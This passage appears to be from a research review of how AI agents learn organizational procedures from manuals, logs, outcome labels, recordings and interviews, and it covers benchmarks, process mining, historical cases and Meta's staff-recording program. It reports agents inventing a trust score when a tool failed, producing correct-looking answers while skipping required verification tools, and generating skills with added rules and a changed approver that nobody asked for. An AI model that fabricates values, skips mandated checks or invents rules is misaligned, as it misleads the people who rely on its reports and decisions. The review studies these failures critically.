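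The example also contains an easily missed change that seems to move the decision from the purchasing department to the employee's own boss. The procedure names the manager of the purchasing department, but the generated skill calls for the employee's "direct approver", and the developer's version gets the manager from the employee's own profile. Purchasing staff would have good reason to object, but they might never see the skill file.

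Each layer in the design has an owner. Business stakeholders own the SOP, which changes perhaps once a year. The operations team manages the contextual knowledge, which might change every quarter, and developers maintain the code and settings. The operations team may include people who do the work, but the design doesn't give frontline workers their own layer or the right to approve what goes into any layer. New knowledge enters through corrections to the skill or answers to the system's questions, and in the experiment a developer supplied it.

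The experiment used eight workflows based on sample procedures from the job site Indeed. For each, a model generated a skill and a developer improved it. The system extracted what the developer had added, divided it between the SOP and the contextual knowledge, and used both to generate the skill again, three times per workflow. A language model then judged whether each of the 24 new skills was functionally equivalent to the developer's version.

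In a plain comparison, 12% were equivalent. The figure rose to 29% when the judge could also see the contextual knowledge, and to 58% when it also had a report on which features stayed the same across repeated runs. The generated skills were the same in all three comparisons, so the increase from 12% to 58% shows that the judge accepted more differences once it had an explanation for them. It does not show that contextual knowledge made the agents better at the work. A more direct test, which generated skills without the contextual knowledge, completed only 19 of its 24 runs because of technical failures.

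Another result is more encouraging for people who maintain such skills. When Nakayama and colleagues revised the SOPs in three ways, the contextual knowledge already stored covered 79.5% of the new gaps. But the study used only one model and eight workflows, and it judged correctness against a developer's edit. It can show whether the system preserves the developer's decisions, but not whether someone who handles expenses would agree with them.

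### How well agents follow procedures now

Early scores on following procedures were low. The first version of *SOP-Bench* (2025) tested agents built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on more than 1,800 tasks in ten areas, such as classifying dangerous goods and registering patients. One type of agent got 27% right, and another, which alternated reasoning with actions, got 48%. When the tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, an agent made up a number between 0 and 100.

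In the final version, by Nandi and colleagues, Claude 4 Opus had the highest average score, 72.4%. Better models explain only part of the rise, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet now scored about 65% with both types of agent. The researchers had changed the tasks and the agents since the earlier version. Newer models did not always do better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3% with the type of agent that had given Claude 4 Opus its best result.

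Clearer procedures can improve an agent's results as much as a better model can. Schabert and Peters rewrote the benchmark's procedures to name the tool for each step, state the thresholds and cover special cases. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, then answered 83% of tasks correctly, up from 61%. With the rewritten procedures, four recent open-weight models correctly completed between 61.0% and 85.5% of tasks while calling at least half of the expected tools.

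*GenericAgent* (2026) reports that its own agent got a perfect score on the benchmark and Anthropic's Claude Code got 85%, but probably on only a selection of the tasks. Schabert and Peters found that a faulty barcode tool in one area of the benchmark leads agents that follow the procedure faithfully to the wrong answer in 41% of cases.

Other tests give more recent results for the larger commercial models. *BizAgentBench* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and respects the protection rules. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. Claude Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in only 2 of 50 runs, so most of its failures came from not reaching the goal. GPT-6 Sol was less dependable across repeated attempts, and its score fell to 40.0% when it had to succeed in all three attempts. Such figures date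 quickly. For example, on a different set of business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.1% and its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 66.5%.

Real procedures can be harder than these tests suggest. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collected procedures that departments of the Chinese company Meituan had given to language models in their work. The most accurate of 18 models got 132 of 397 tasks completely right. In one conversation, a customer threatened to file a complaint but ended with "I'll let it slide this time." Models failed to recognize that the customer had decided not to complain. The models in that test are now old, but the version of the paper published in July 2026 (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still found that nearly all the models it tested struggled.

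How Wang and colleagues prepared the tasks matters more for choosing sources. Some procedures contradicted themselves, so the researchers asked the people who used them what the procedures meant, then corrected the text so that each task had one right answer. An agent at work would have the uncorrected text and might have nobody to ask.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

Stronger models are better at applying a written rule, but they may also be better at reaching a plausible answer without it. On SOP-Bench's procedure for checking the identity and background of a business, Schabert and Peters found that 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs in which the agent used none of the prescribed verification tools. The figure was 48% for Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four models. A bank that relied on such an answer would have approved a business without checking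 it, and could not tell this from the answer alone.

This case was extreme, as such shortcuts made up 2.1% to 4.5% of trials across all the procedures. Making the text more explicit did not prevent them. With DeepSeek V3.2, they rose from 0.3% to 5.1% of correct answers, apparently because the clearer text let the model work out the result without doing the checks. Giving agents one step at a time cut shortcuts to 0.2% or 0.3% of trials, partly because the software withheld each step until the agent reported finishing the one before. The improvement also depends on the scoring. When Schabert and Peters required agents to use every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with one step at a time.

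A careful designer can detect that a written check was skipped, but a rule that a model or developer made up is harder to notice. In an earlier round of the IBM Japan experiment, a language model wrote a 21-line expense procedure, which grew into a skill of about 1,050 lines. The added rules included four levels of backup approver and reminders or escalations on days 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15. These rules are sensible, but they did not come from anyone who processed expenses, and in the skill file they look as official as the $250 limit.

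Better models will probably make such additions more sensible, and on many routine points a sensible default is all an organization needs. But they cannot work out from the text what a particular company does with a claim for exactly $250, because the text does not contain the answer. The answer may be in past cases, which an agent could search or mine for skills, or a clerk may know it. IBM Japan's system can list such gaps as questions before it generates a skill, and whoever runs it could send them to the people who process the claims.

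## Learning from logs, tickets and case records

An agent can learn from a company's past cases what the manual leaves unclear. If clerks paid forty expense claims for exactly $250 without asking anyone, the agent can infer that the limit for paying without approval includes $250. Logs and case files also cover thousands of cases that nobody remembers, and they can contradict both the manual and what people say in interviews.

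Logs, tickets and case records contain what someone decided the software would record, plus what workers filled in with a reader in mind, such as a supervisor, an auditor or an insurer. They are therefore a less direct view of work as done than they appear.

### Good reasons for bad clinic records

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel spent several years studying how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. His team had full access to the files and expected closely supervised coders to extract the facts, but they soon had to hire sociology graduates instead and let them make inferences. Garfinkel (2000) describes this in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a 1967 chapter on "good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records.

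Almost all of the 661 files recorded the patient's sex and the clinician at the intake interview, but only 39% recorded the patient's occupation. Motivation for therapy, which could plausibly affect who got treatment, appeared directly in 28%. The coders inferred it in another 40% and found nothing about it in the rest.

Some of the gaps exist because certain facts take more effort to collect. A clinician can see roughly how old a patient is but has to ask about a work history. Garfinkel thought that money alone would not fix the rest. Staff did not know what questions people would later use a record to answer, and they knew that someone might use the details against them. Many also cared more about treating patients than about paperwork.

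The forms could also force a clinician to answer yes or no when he knew that both answers would misrepresent the case. He could write a note in the margin, but the same problem came up on many items and with many patients. If he followed the form to help the researchers, he distorted the case. When the clinic changed a procedure, the meaning of a printed question could also change while its wording stayed the same. An agent that learned from ten years of answers to that question might treat two different practices as one.

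Garfinkel mainly argues that people can read a file in two ways. An "actuarial" reader treats it like a record of loan payments, in which the terms are standard and anyone with basic instruction can spot a missing entry. A "contractual" reader uses it to show that the clinic and the patient dealt with each other as they should have. Nobody knows in advance whether a court, the state or the university will ask for such evidence, so staff collect fragments that a colleague could later assemble into a defensible case, using her knowledge of the people involved and how the clinic works. The files served the clinic well as contractual records, though they frustrated the researchers.

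Garfinkel observed that the same faults recur from clinic to clinic and resist correction, which suggests that stricter managers would not have produced better files. Software can now require every field to be filled before a form closes, but a clinician who has no answer would then have to enter something anyway. A language model could also infer a patient's motivation from the notes, much as the coders did. Unless someone labels these inferences as such, later users will take them for recorded facts.

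Garfinkel's evidence for the gaps in the files is stronger than his evidence for their cause. He counted the missing items, but not how often anyone used a file to defend the clinic. He also did not assume that the contractual reading was the most common.

### Police reports and auditors' papers

People who fear a hostile reader can change even the order of events in a record. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply ‘What Happened’*, discusses a 1994 study of police officers' and auditors' records by John Van Maanen and Brian Pentland. They quote Van Maanen's earlier fieldwork, in which an officer called Barnes gave his sergeant his reports on an incident. The sergeant told him to claim that the kick to his face came before he entered the patrol wagon, or he would certainly get a serious brutality complaint. After two rewrites, the sergeant said the report "covered their asses."

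Van Maanen and Pentland distinguish the technical use of records, which is to help someone remember or decide, from the rhetorical use, which is to persuade others that the work was legitimate and rational. They argue that the rhetorical use generally matters more to the people who produce police reports and auditors' working papers, the files that document the checks behind an audit. A complete set of working papers can persuade a reader that the auditor used a proper method, but it may contain much less about how the auditor noticed that a figure looked odd.

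Officers learn to write such reports through training, experience and help from colleagues, and they pick up stock phrases. An agent that learned from the reports would probably become good at writing acceptable ones. That is useful if the task is report writing, but the reports are a poor guide to how officers make arrests.

Some incidents are never formally recorded. Albert Meehan, whose work Trace also reviews, studied an American suburb where residents pressed the police not to arrest their children. The police made few formal records of juveniles and relied more on small internal cards. Officers could write anything on the cards, but their notes were cryptic and had no room for the full story. Meehan found that towns with apparently equal levels of juvenile misbehavior could have very different official crime rates. A model trained on the arrest records would partly learn how much influence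 parents had over the police in each town.

Police work is an extreme case, because officers often write for readers who may accuse them. An invoice clerk has less to fear, but the staff in Suchman's accounting office also completed their files with auditors in mind.

### What software records and what people type

Software creates some records automatically. Hospital systems, for example, keep audit logs of who opened or changed a patient's chart. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* used such logs, where each entry had a time, a user, a patient and an action. Nobody writes these entries to persuade a reader, so they don't go through the kind of editing the sergeant asked for.

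Audit logs record the use of software, not the nursing itself. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* used the number of charts a nurse opened in a shift to estimate her number of patients, and her switches between patients to estimate mental effort. Tiase, Sward and Facelli (2024), in *A Scalable and Extensible Logical Data Model*, acknowledge that audit logs can measure nursing workload only as far as documentation represents the work. If a nurse spends twenty minutes calming a frightened patient, the log may show only a gap.

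Timestamps can also mislead, because software often records when someone entered a task rather than when they did it. A nurse who gives a medicine at eight and enters it at eleven may appear to have given it three hours late. If she enters five tasks on one form at the end of her shift, all five may carry the same time, with no record of their order.

Workers can explain things in typed entries that an automatic log cannot, but their entries are less uniform. In one hospital's records, *Using a Text Mining Approach to Explore the Recording Quality* found nine names for inserting an intravenous catheter, from "ON CATH" to "inserting tube." The researchers had to recode the entries before they could analyze them, which requires someone to decide which names mean the same act. A fixed menu would avoid this problem but force workers to put unusual cases in the nearest category.

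Workers may also keep their most useful notes outside the official record. Ngin, in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, distinguishes nurses' administrative records, which mostly go into the patient's medical record, from their clinical records, which mostly do not. Nurses found the clinical records more useful in their practice. A hospital that gives an agent only the medical record therefore leaves out much of what nurses rely on.

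Other entries are made to secure payment or to protect the person making them. Insurers' requirements have long influenced what data a clinic keeps, and a billing code may fit the payment rules better than it fits the patient. According to research that Trace cites, parole officers sometimes start a record to threaten a parolee or to protect themselves from a supervisor. An agent reading the record would find the violation but not why the officer chose to record it that day.

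Automatic and typed data can be hard to tell apart, for example when a form fills in a default answer that nobody chose. In *Whom Should We Regard as Responsible for Health Record Inaccuracies*, Akgün and Feder (2025) trace the reliability of health data to what patients report, what clinicians enter and how people program the system. They argue that patients, clinicians, programmers and others should share responsibility for that reliability.

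### From an event log to a process map

Process mining is a set of methods for reconstructing a workflow from such records. An analyst first decides what counts as one case. In the hospital example in *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021), a case is one patient's visit, and each recorded activity during the visit is an event. The analyst gives every event a case number, an activity name and a time, and the collected events form an event log.

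Suppose an office's official procedure is to receive an invoice, match it with the order, get a manager's approval and pay. After the analyst sorts the events by invoice and time, the log for six invoices might look like this:

| Invoice | Steps in the order the software recorded them |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive, match, approve, pay |
| 2 | Receive, match, approve, pay |
| 3 | Receive, match, approve, pay |
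| 4 | Receive, match, call supplier, match, approve, pay |
| 5 | Receive, match, pay, approve |
| 6 | Receive, match, pay, approve |

A simple algorithm then counts how often one step directly follows another. "Match" follows "receive" six times. "Approve" follows "match" four times, "pay" follows it twice and "call supplier" follows it once. "Pay" follows "approve" four times, "approve" follows "pay" twice, and "match" follows "call supplier" once. The software draws a process map with a box for each step and an arrow for each of these pairs, labeled with its count.

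Approval and payment occur in both orders in the log, so some algorithms treat the order as irrelevant. The map also permits routes that no invoice in the log took, such as a call to the supplier followed by payment before approval.

Maps of real logs can be too tangled to read, so analysts often hide the rare arrows. If this analyst hides every arrow with a count below three, only "receive, match, approve, pay" remains. The map then matches the official procedure, although half of the invoices did not follow it.

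The analyst can also compare how each invoice was handled with the official procedure and note any differences, which is called conformance checking. Invoices 5 and 6 fail at payment because no approval has been recorded yet. Invoice 4 also fails, because the procedure has no step for calling the supplier, even though the call may have prevented a wrong payment.

The choice of case also affects the result. In Suchman's accounting office, the clerk solved the puzzle of the overdue bill by comparing several invoices for the same order. A log organized by invoice would split that work across separate cases.

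### Noise, violation or good practice

Invoices 5 and 6 might have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the supplier was about to stop deliveries while the manager was traveling, so she approved the payments by phone and clicked "approve" the next day. The log would look the same if the clerk had paid without permission.

An analyst looking for the usual route would filter out the two invoices as noise. A compliance officer would call them violations, and a process designer might see a sensible practice and add a way to record approval by phone. All three would be using the same data for different purposes.

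Researchers similarly disagree about workarounds, which are intentional departures from a prescribed process. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, regard workarounds in health records as generally suboptimal and a possible danger to patients. Beerepoot and Van de Weerd (2018), in *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, accept that workarounds can do harm or express resistance to a system, but add that they can show where the system does not fit the work. Each view can be right about some workarounds, and an analyst usually needs to know why people departed from the process to tell which view applies.

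Logs work well for following up a workaround that someone has already explained. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, by Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, used interviews, observation and process mining to study eight workarounds in a clinical process at a Dutch hospital. The study showed that event data could reveal how often workarounds found through fieldwork occurred.

Starting from the data is harder. *Putting the SWORD to the Test* describes a system that searches logs for 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround. It helped analysts identify 11 types of workaround in two hospital departments, but they still had to judge which suspicious patterns were real workarounds. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (Wijnhoven, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that people at a medium-sized company had to interpret the software's indicators. The company's official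 processes were also incomplete, which makes it hard to say what departs from them.

Some workarounds leave no trace in event logs. Outmazgin and Soffer searched the logs of five real processes for six types of workaround that they knew from practice. They could detect four, but the other two did not show up in event logs. Van der Waal (2022) points out that a log contains nothing useful if both the normal route and the workaround happen outside the system.

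A partly visible workaround may be the most dangerous kind for an agent. An agent that learned from the filtered map would wait for approval and perhaps lose the supplier. One that learned from invoices 5 and 6 might pay first and seek approval later, without the phone call that made this acceptable.

### What outcome labels add

Outcome labels, which mark whether a case went well or badly, could help an agent choose which of these routes to copy. Kang and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft ran an experiment that directly measured how much such labels help.

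The researchers compared skills written from the same mix of successes and failures with and without labels, and also tested skills written from successful runs alone. From each kind of evidence, the skill-writing model wrote either a step-by-step plan or what the researchers call an ontology, which describes the people, records and rules involved without prescribing an order. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the 48.9% baseline on the enterprise support tasks.

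| Evidence | Step-by-step plan | Ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | +2.4 | −0.5 |
| Successes and failures, labeled | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Successes and failures, unlabeled | +1.0 | −0.4 |

Averaged over the two forms, the labeled mix scored 2.4 points higher than successful runs alone (95% interval 0.8 to 4.1), and withholding the labels lowered the score by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.4 to 4.7). Neither interval includes zero, so both differences are probably real, though small.

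Two hotel tasks suggest how the labels helped. In both, the agent had to upgrade three rooms in a group booking. The ontologies written from labeled runs specified one combined charge, and all ten attempts succeeded. Without the labels, the agent charged the rooms separately or not at all, and all ten attempts failed.

Labels also misled the model on some tasks. A car-insurance skill written from labeled runs required a signed form before adding an excluded driver, because the model had generalized a rule from another state. The agent failed all five attempts with this skill but succeeded in four of five with the one written from unlabeled runs. A label applies to a whole run, so the model has to infer which steps made the run succeed.

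The study does not isolate the effect of either change, because the successful runs came from easier tasks than the mixed runs did, and the instructions to the skill-writing model changed along with the labels. Neither comparison showed a clear difference on the banking, law and consulting tasks.

Even the unlabeled mix was more informative than most companies' records, because the researchers had used the outcomes to select it. In another test, they chose tasks and runs at random and withheld the labels. None of the resulting skills clearly helped in any of the five support areas. Some still helped elsewhere, with gains of 4.5 points for plans in management consulting and 2.5 points for ontologies in law.

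All of these traces came from AI agents rather than workers. A language model both did the tasks and wrote the skills, and other models could play the customers. The traces included the agents' messages and software actions, while a clerk's log might omit the phone call that explains a payment. The experiment cannot show whether labels would matter more or less for workers' records. They could matter more because those records contain fewer clues about why a case went well, or less because workplace labels are likely to be less consistent than those in a benchmark.

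### Who decides that a case went well

Runs in the support benchmark passed only if they matched a prepared correct state, so a difference in wording could make a run fail. In the consulting help desk tasks, 207 of the 1,677 failed runs with skills differed from the correct state only in ticket text or other ticket details. A manager might have counted many of them as successes, although such details sometimes matter to whoever reads the ticket next.

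A company rarely has a correct final state prepared for each of its past cases. Kang and colleagues note that it may have no outcome labels, because privacy and compliance rules can prevent anyone from inspecting and grading users' traces at scale. Its engineers will then be tempted to use whatever status the system already records. A support ticket may be marked "resolved" because the worker fixed the problem, or because the customer gave up and the software closed the ticket after a week. The engineers could use customer ratings or supervisors' reviews instead, but these also reflect what particular people wanted from the case.

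The manager approved invoice 5 by phone, and the payment went out before anyone recorded the approval. The supplier would call this a success because the money arrived on time, but an auditor might call it a failure because the payment came before the recorded approval. Skills based on the supplier's label would encourage an agent to pay, and skills based on the auditor's would encourage it to wait, but an agent could not learn about the phone call from either label.

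People also have reason to influence labels that affect them. If a help desk judges its staff by the number of tickets they close, some will close tickets too early, and an agent could learn to treat those early closures as successes. Labels taken from old hiring or lending decisions can perpetuate discrimination. Experts' labels are also open to dispute, even when they are used only to test an agent.

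An organization can reduce these problems by recording who set each label and keeping different people's labels separate. The cases that people labeled differently are the best ones to discuss with the workers who handled them. For invoice 5, the clerk could explain in a minute what happened on the phone, which can't be learned from the log.

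## Learning from recordings of skilled workers

If the phone system had recorded the manager approving invoice 5, an agent could have learned why the clerk paid before any approval appeared in the log. Recordings can preserve some of a worker's tacit knowledge because they keep details that nobody would think to type into a form or manual, such as the order in which a support worker asks questions or the wording that calms an angry customer. They do not show what people were thinking. A screen recording of the clerk in Suchman's accounting office would show her going back to the invoice for item 8, but not that she had noticed the page number.

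Recordings show many ways to do a job, with better and worse results, while a manual usually gives one approved way. Whoever collects the recordings therefore has to decide whose performance the agent should copy. They need a measure of good work to do this, and they would often choose different people if they used a different measure.

### Taylor's stopwatch

Employers faced this choice long before they had software. Frederick Winslow Taylor, who had risen from laborer to chief engineer at a Philadelphia steel company, admitted in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that foremen knew far less about the work than their workmen combined. He wanted managers to gather this traditional knowledge and turn it into rules and formulas.

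His method began with ten or fifteen workers who were especially good at a job, preferably from different firms and different parts of the country. An analyst broke each worker's actions into elementary movements and timed each one with a stopwatch. The analyst then dropped the useless movements and combined the quickest ones, with the best tools, into a single series. Managers taught this series to everyone.

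The model was therefore a composite, and it could be a way of working that none of the fifteen had ever used. Taylor chose its parts mainly for speed. He also did not assume that skilled workers had found the best method. His metal-cutting experiments ran for 26 years and produced slide rules for setting a machine's speed. He wrote that in one shop the slide rules let his team run a machine at two and a half to nine times the rate of a mechanic with at least ten years' experience. Taylor was promoting his own system, so the figure may be exaggerated. But a recording of the best current worker shows only how well someone does the job now, which may be well short of what is possible.

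Taylor complained that workers went slowly so that employers would not learn how fast a job could go. An employer who knew could cut the rate paid for each piece. In August 1911, molders at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out after a time-study man began timing their work. In 1915 Congress barred the army from paying for time studies.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways of automating machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. The historian David Noble compared them in *Forces of Production* (1984).

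General Electric and a few smaller firms built record-playback machines. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its own movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat those movements and cut another part. The machinist had set the speed and depth of each cut partly by watching the chips and listening to the tool. The tape stored the resulting movements but not the skill used to choose them, so the machine would cut a harder piece of metal in exactly the same way.

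With numerical control, nobody had to make the part first. A programmer worked from the engineer's drawing, calculated the path of the cutter and put the numbers on a tape. John Parsons, whose company made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, proposed the idea. The Air Force began paying for it in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952.

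Numerical control became the standard, and record-playback largely disappeared from machine tools. However, painting robots later used a similar method, in which a skilled painter guides the robot's arm through the job once.

Noble thought control over the work strongly influenced the outcome. Record-playback left the machinist in charge of how to cut the part and how fast, while numerical control moved those decisions to an office run by management. American manufacturers had just been through a wave of strikes, and Noble quotes engineers and managers who saw this shift as an advantage. He also thought engineers were drawn to a method they could specify completely in mathematics, without depending on a worker.

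His critics give more weight to the parts being made. New military aircraft had curved and tapered parts that required the cutter to move in three or more directions at once, which a machinist turning handwheels could hardly do smoothly. A recorded tape also kept the machinist's hesitations and mistakes. If the design changed, the machinist might have to record the part again, whereas a programmer could change some numbers. The Air Force could also send the same program to several contractors and expect the same part from each. J. Francis Reintjes, who later directed the MIT laboratory, told this history in *Numerical Control* (1991) largely as a series of engineering problems and solutions.

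These reasons explain the choice well for aircraft parts, but less well for the simpler parts that ordinary shops cut every day, since a machinist could easily have made a good first copy of those. Noble also gave the Air Force a large role. By his count, the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and it paid for more than a hundred machines in its contractors' factories. Record-playback never had comparable funding, so nobody knows how good it could have become. The Air Force's need for complicated parts may explain why numerical control existed, and managers' wish for control may help explain why so many other firms wanted it.

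The new machines still needed skilled operators, who slowed the machine or corrected the tape when programs contained errors, tools wore down or castings varied. In the early 1980s, Hartmann, Nicholas, Sorge and Warner compared factories in Britain and West Germany that used computerized versions of these machines, and found that German firms more often let the operators do some of the programming. Machinists could therefore put their own account of the work into the programs where managers let them.

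### Learning from the best support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studies a recent attempt to copy skilled workers. A company that sold business software had thousands of support workers, many of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat. An AI developer trained a tool on records of past chats, which were labeled with whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the worker was a top performer. The developer used these labels to find what successful workers did differently. During live chats, the tool suggested replies and relevant technical documents, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

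The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it. Across more than 5,000 workers, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for the least skilled and least experienced. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

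The most skilled and experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), which reviewed an earlier version of the study, also reports that the tool did not significantly help them.

This pattern is to be expected if the tool passed on the best workers' habits to everyone else, and other evidence supports that explanation. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), summarizing the research, notes that the suggestions led low-skilled workers to communicate more like high-skilled ones. Workers who had used the tool also kept some of their improvement during outages, so they had probably learned from it. Gains were largest for moderately rare problems, because workers already knew how to solve the common ones and the tool had too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

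The study compared work done with the tool to work done without it. Since it did not test tools trained on top performers against tools trained on average workers, it cannot show how much the choice of workers to learn from mattered. The tool also used an early language model. A current model would start with more knowledge of software support, so the recordings might add less general skill and more local detail.

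Much of what workers learned from the tool came from top performers, who gained the least from it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay top performers for their data. Without payment, a worker whose bonus depends on outperforming her colleagues loses by being recorded.

### What the measures leave out

The developer needed measures that it could apply to hundreds of thousands of chats, and problems solved and minutes spent are easy to count. But these measures miss some good support work. A worker who takes the hardest cases from her colleagues will look slow. Another who notices that forty customers have the same fault, and persuades the engineers to fix it, prevents many chats that would have counted in her favor. A system that learned from the fastest workers would be unlikely to copy either of them.

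The study's main result was a gain in problems solved per hour, a measure that combines the two things the tool had learned to improve. That gain mostly shows that the tool worked as its makers intended. The researchers also found that customers' satisfaction scores barely changed on average, but customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. These results make it less likely that workers were simply rushing people off the chat, but they provide little evidence about whether a customer's software was working a month later.

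An average gain can hide a loss for some workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which weaker customer-service workers improved in both speed and quality when they had an AI assistant, but the top fifth got worse. Their customers gave them lower ratings, expressed dissatisfaction more often and came back more often with another request.

These workers used the assistant less than others did and were more skeptical of it, so they probably weren't copying poor suggestions. They were handling several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from a conversation in its later stages and replied more slowly. The researchers conclude that the assistant probably disrupted routines that had worked well. A transcript of one chat shows very little of the skill of keeping track of several customers at once. An agent that can hold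 any number of chats may not need that skill, but a company's best workers need it to stay good at the job.

### Building a skill from one colleague

Some tools learn from a single person. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that turns material a colleague left behind into an agent skill. Its main example is a teammate who leaves and takes her standards for reviewing code with her. Most of the material is written, so it is a recording only in a loose sense, but it preserves how someone worked from day to day instead of a procedure written for others.

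The process has five steps:

1. The user names the colleague, adds a short profile if they wish and supplies material such as design documents, emails, screenshots, code-review comments or chats exported from Slack or WeChat.
2. The software converts everything into a common format and stores it in a folder on the user's computer.
3. It analyzes the material twice. One analysis looks for how the colleague works, including procedures, standards and rules of thumb. The other looks for how she communicates, for example when she tends to push back.
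4. It writes the results to two files that people can read and edit, and combines them into one skill. The user can also run the work part or the communication part alone.
5. The user installs the skill in an agent such as Claude Code or Codex and corrects it in ordinary language.

A skill based on a careful code reviewer might include instructions to check first how a program verifies users' identities and handles their input, and to leave smaller matters for later. If the skill's user objects that "he would not say that," the software records the situation, the wrong response and the right one. It saves the old version of the skill before each correction so the user can restore it.

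No step checks whether the colleague was good at the job. The user makes that judgment by choosing her, and there are no outcome labels to test it. A reviewer who blocks many changes may have prevented serious failures or merely delayed her team, and her comments would look much the same in both cases. The comments also omit whatever she settled in conversation, including the times she waived a rule.

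Corrections create another problem when the colleague has already left. The person who says "she would push back here" may be a manager who remembers her as stricter than she was, or who wishes she had been stricter. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can build in an editor's bias and make disputed evidence look more settled than it is. They recommend that the people concerned take part explicitly and that nobody be forced to use the system. The software cannot enforce this, because a user with access to the chats can supply them without asking the people concerned.

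Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces a person or improves anyone's work. They say that showing either would take further studies, for example of whether the skill catches the same problems in code as the expert did. In late May 2026 the project's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors, which is evidence of interest but not of quality. As with any written skill, the colleague can dispute the files line by line, but only if someone shows them to her.

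### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta told employees in the United States that it would record how they used their work computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and occasionally take screenshots. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the tool covered hundreds of websites, including Google, GitHub and Slack.

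According to an internal memo, Meta needed the recordings as examples for its models, which were poor at some ordinary computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said that the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. But Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a larger aim in a separate memo that week. He wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them, and to learn from the moments when employees felt a need to step in. The spokesperson confirmed that the recordings would contribute to this effort. Meta was also preparing to lay off 10% of its workforce from May 20.

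A model can learn to use a menu from almost anyone's clicks, so Meta had little need to select its best performers. In leaked audio of an April 30 staff meeting, a speaker whom Common Dreams identifies as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and mentions the average intelligence of people at the company. NDTV could not verify the recording. If it is real, Meta was roughly treating employment at the company as its measure of good work.

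That standard becomes too loose once agents are supposed to learn when to intervene. An engineer may stop an agent because its code is unsafe, because she prefers her own style, or because her manager wants the feature by Friday. The mouse movements would be the same in each case, so whoever uses the recordings would have to decide which interventions were good. Meta did not explain publicly how it would do that.

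Bosworth first told employees they could not opt out on their work laptops, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports, and by early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the program. In their letter, which the Hacker News user zeroonetwothree reposted in *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, they demanded that Meta not collect computer-use data to train AI and wrote that they had asked about privacy reviews but had not received a completed one. Employees feared that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that it would help build their replacements.

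American employees had little legal protection. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law does not limit worker monitoring and that state laws at most require employers to inform workers of it in general terms. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto thought that European law would probably forbid the program. Meta had installed the tool only on computers in the United States, but it could still capture messages that colleagues in other countries sent to those computers. According to HR Grapevine (2026), Meta said that it had informed staff outside the United States when this might happen.

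On June 2 Meta made concessions. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Meta also reduced the drain on their laptop batteries. heise's *After protests* adds that the tool would summarize what people did instead of storing their exact words. A summary intrudes less, but it loses some of the detail that makes a recording more useful than a log, and it depends on which details the summarizing software keeps.

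Three weeks later, Meta paused the program to investigate a security problem. An employee had reported that the collected data was open to everyone at the company. According to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the exposed material included private conversations and data about people's performance. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly looked at the data. The company had promised not to use the recordings to assess performance, but that promise could not prevent a manager from seeing them if the files were open.

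By then, or soon afterwards, the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the program was still suspended in mid-September. Meta had not canceled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings before the pause, so employees do not know whether a model has already learned from their work. If one has, removing what it learned would be much harder than deleting the files.

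## Asking workers what they know

Interviews can supply reasons that logs and recordings leave out. They also let workers choose what to say, so an agent built from interviews learns the accounts that people were able and willing to give.

### The knowledge engineers of the 1980s

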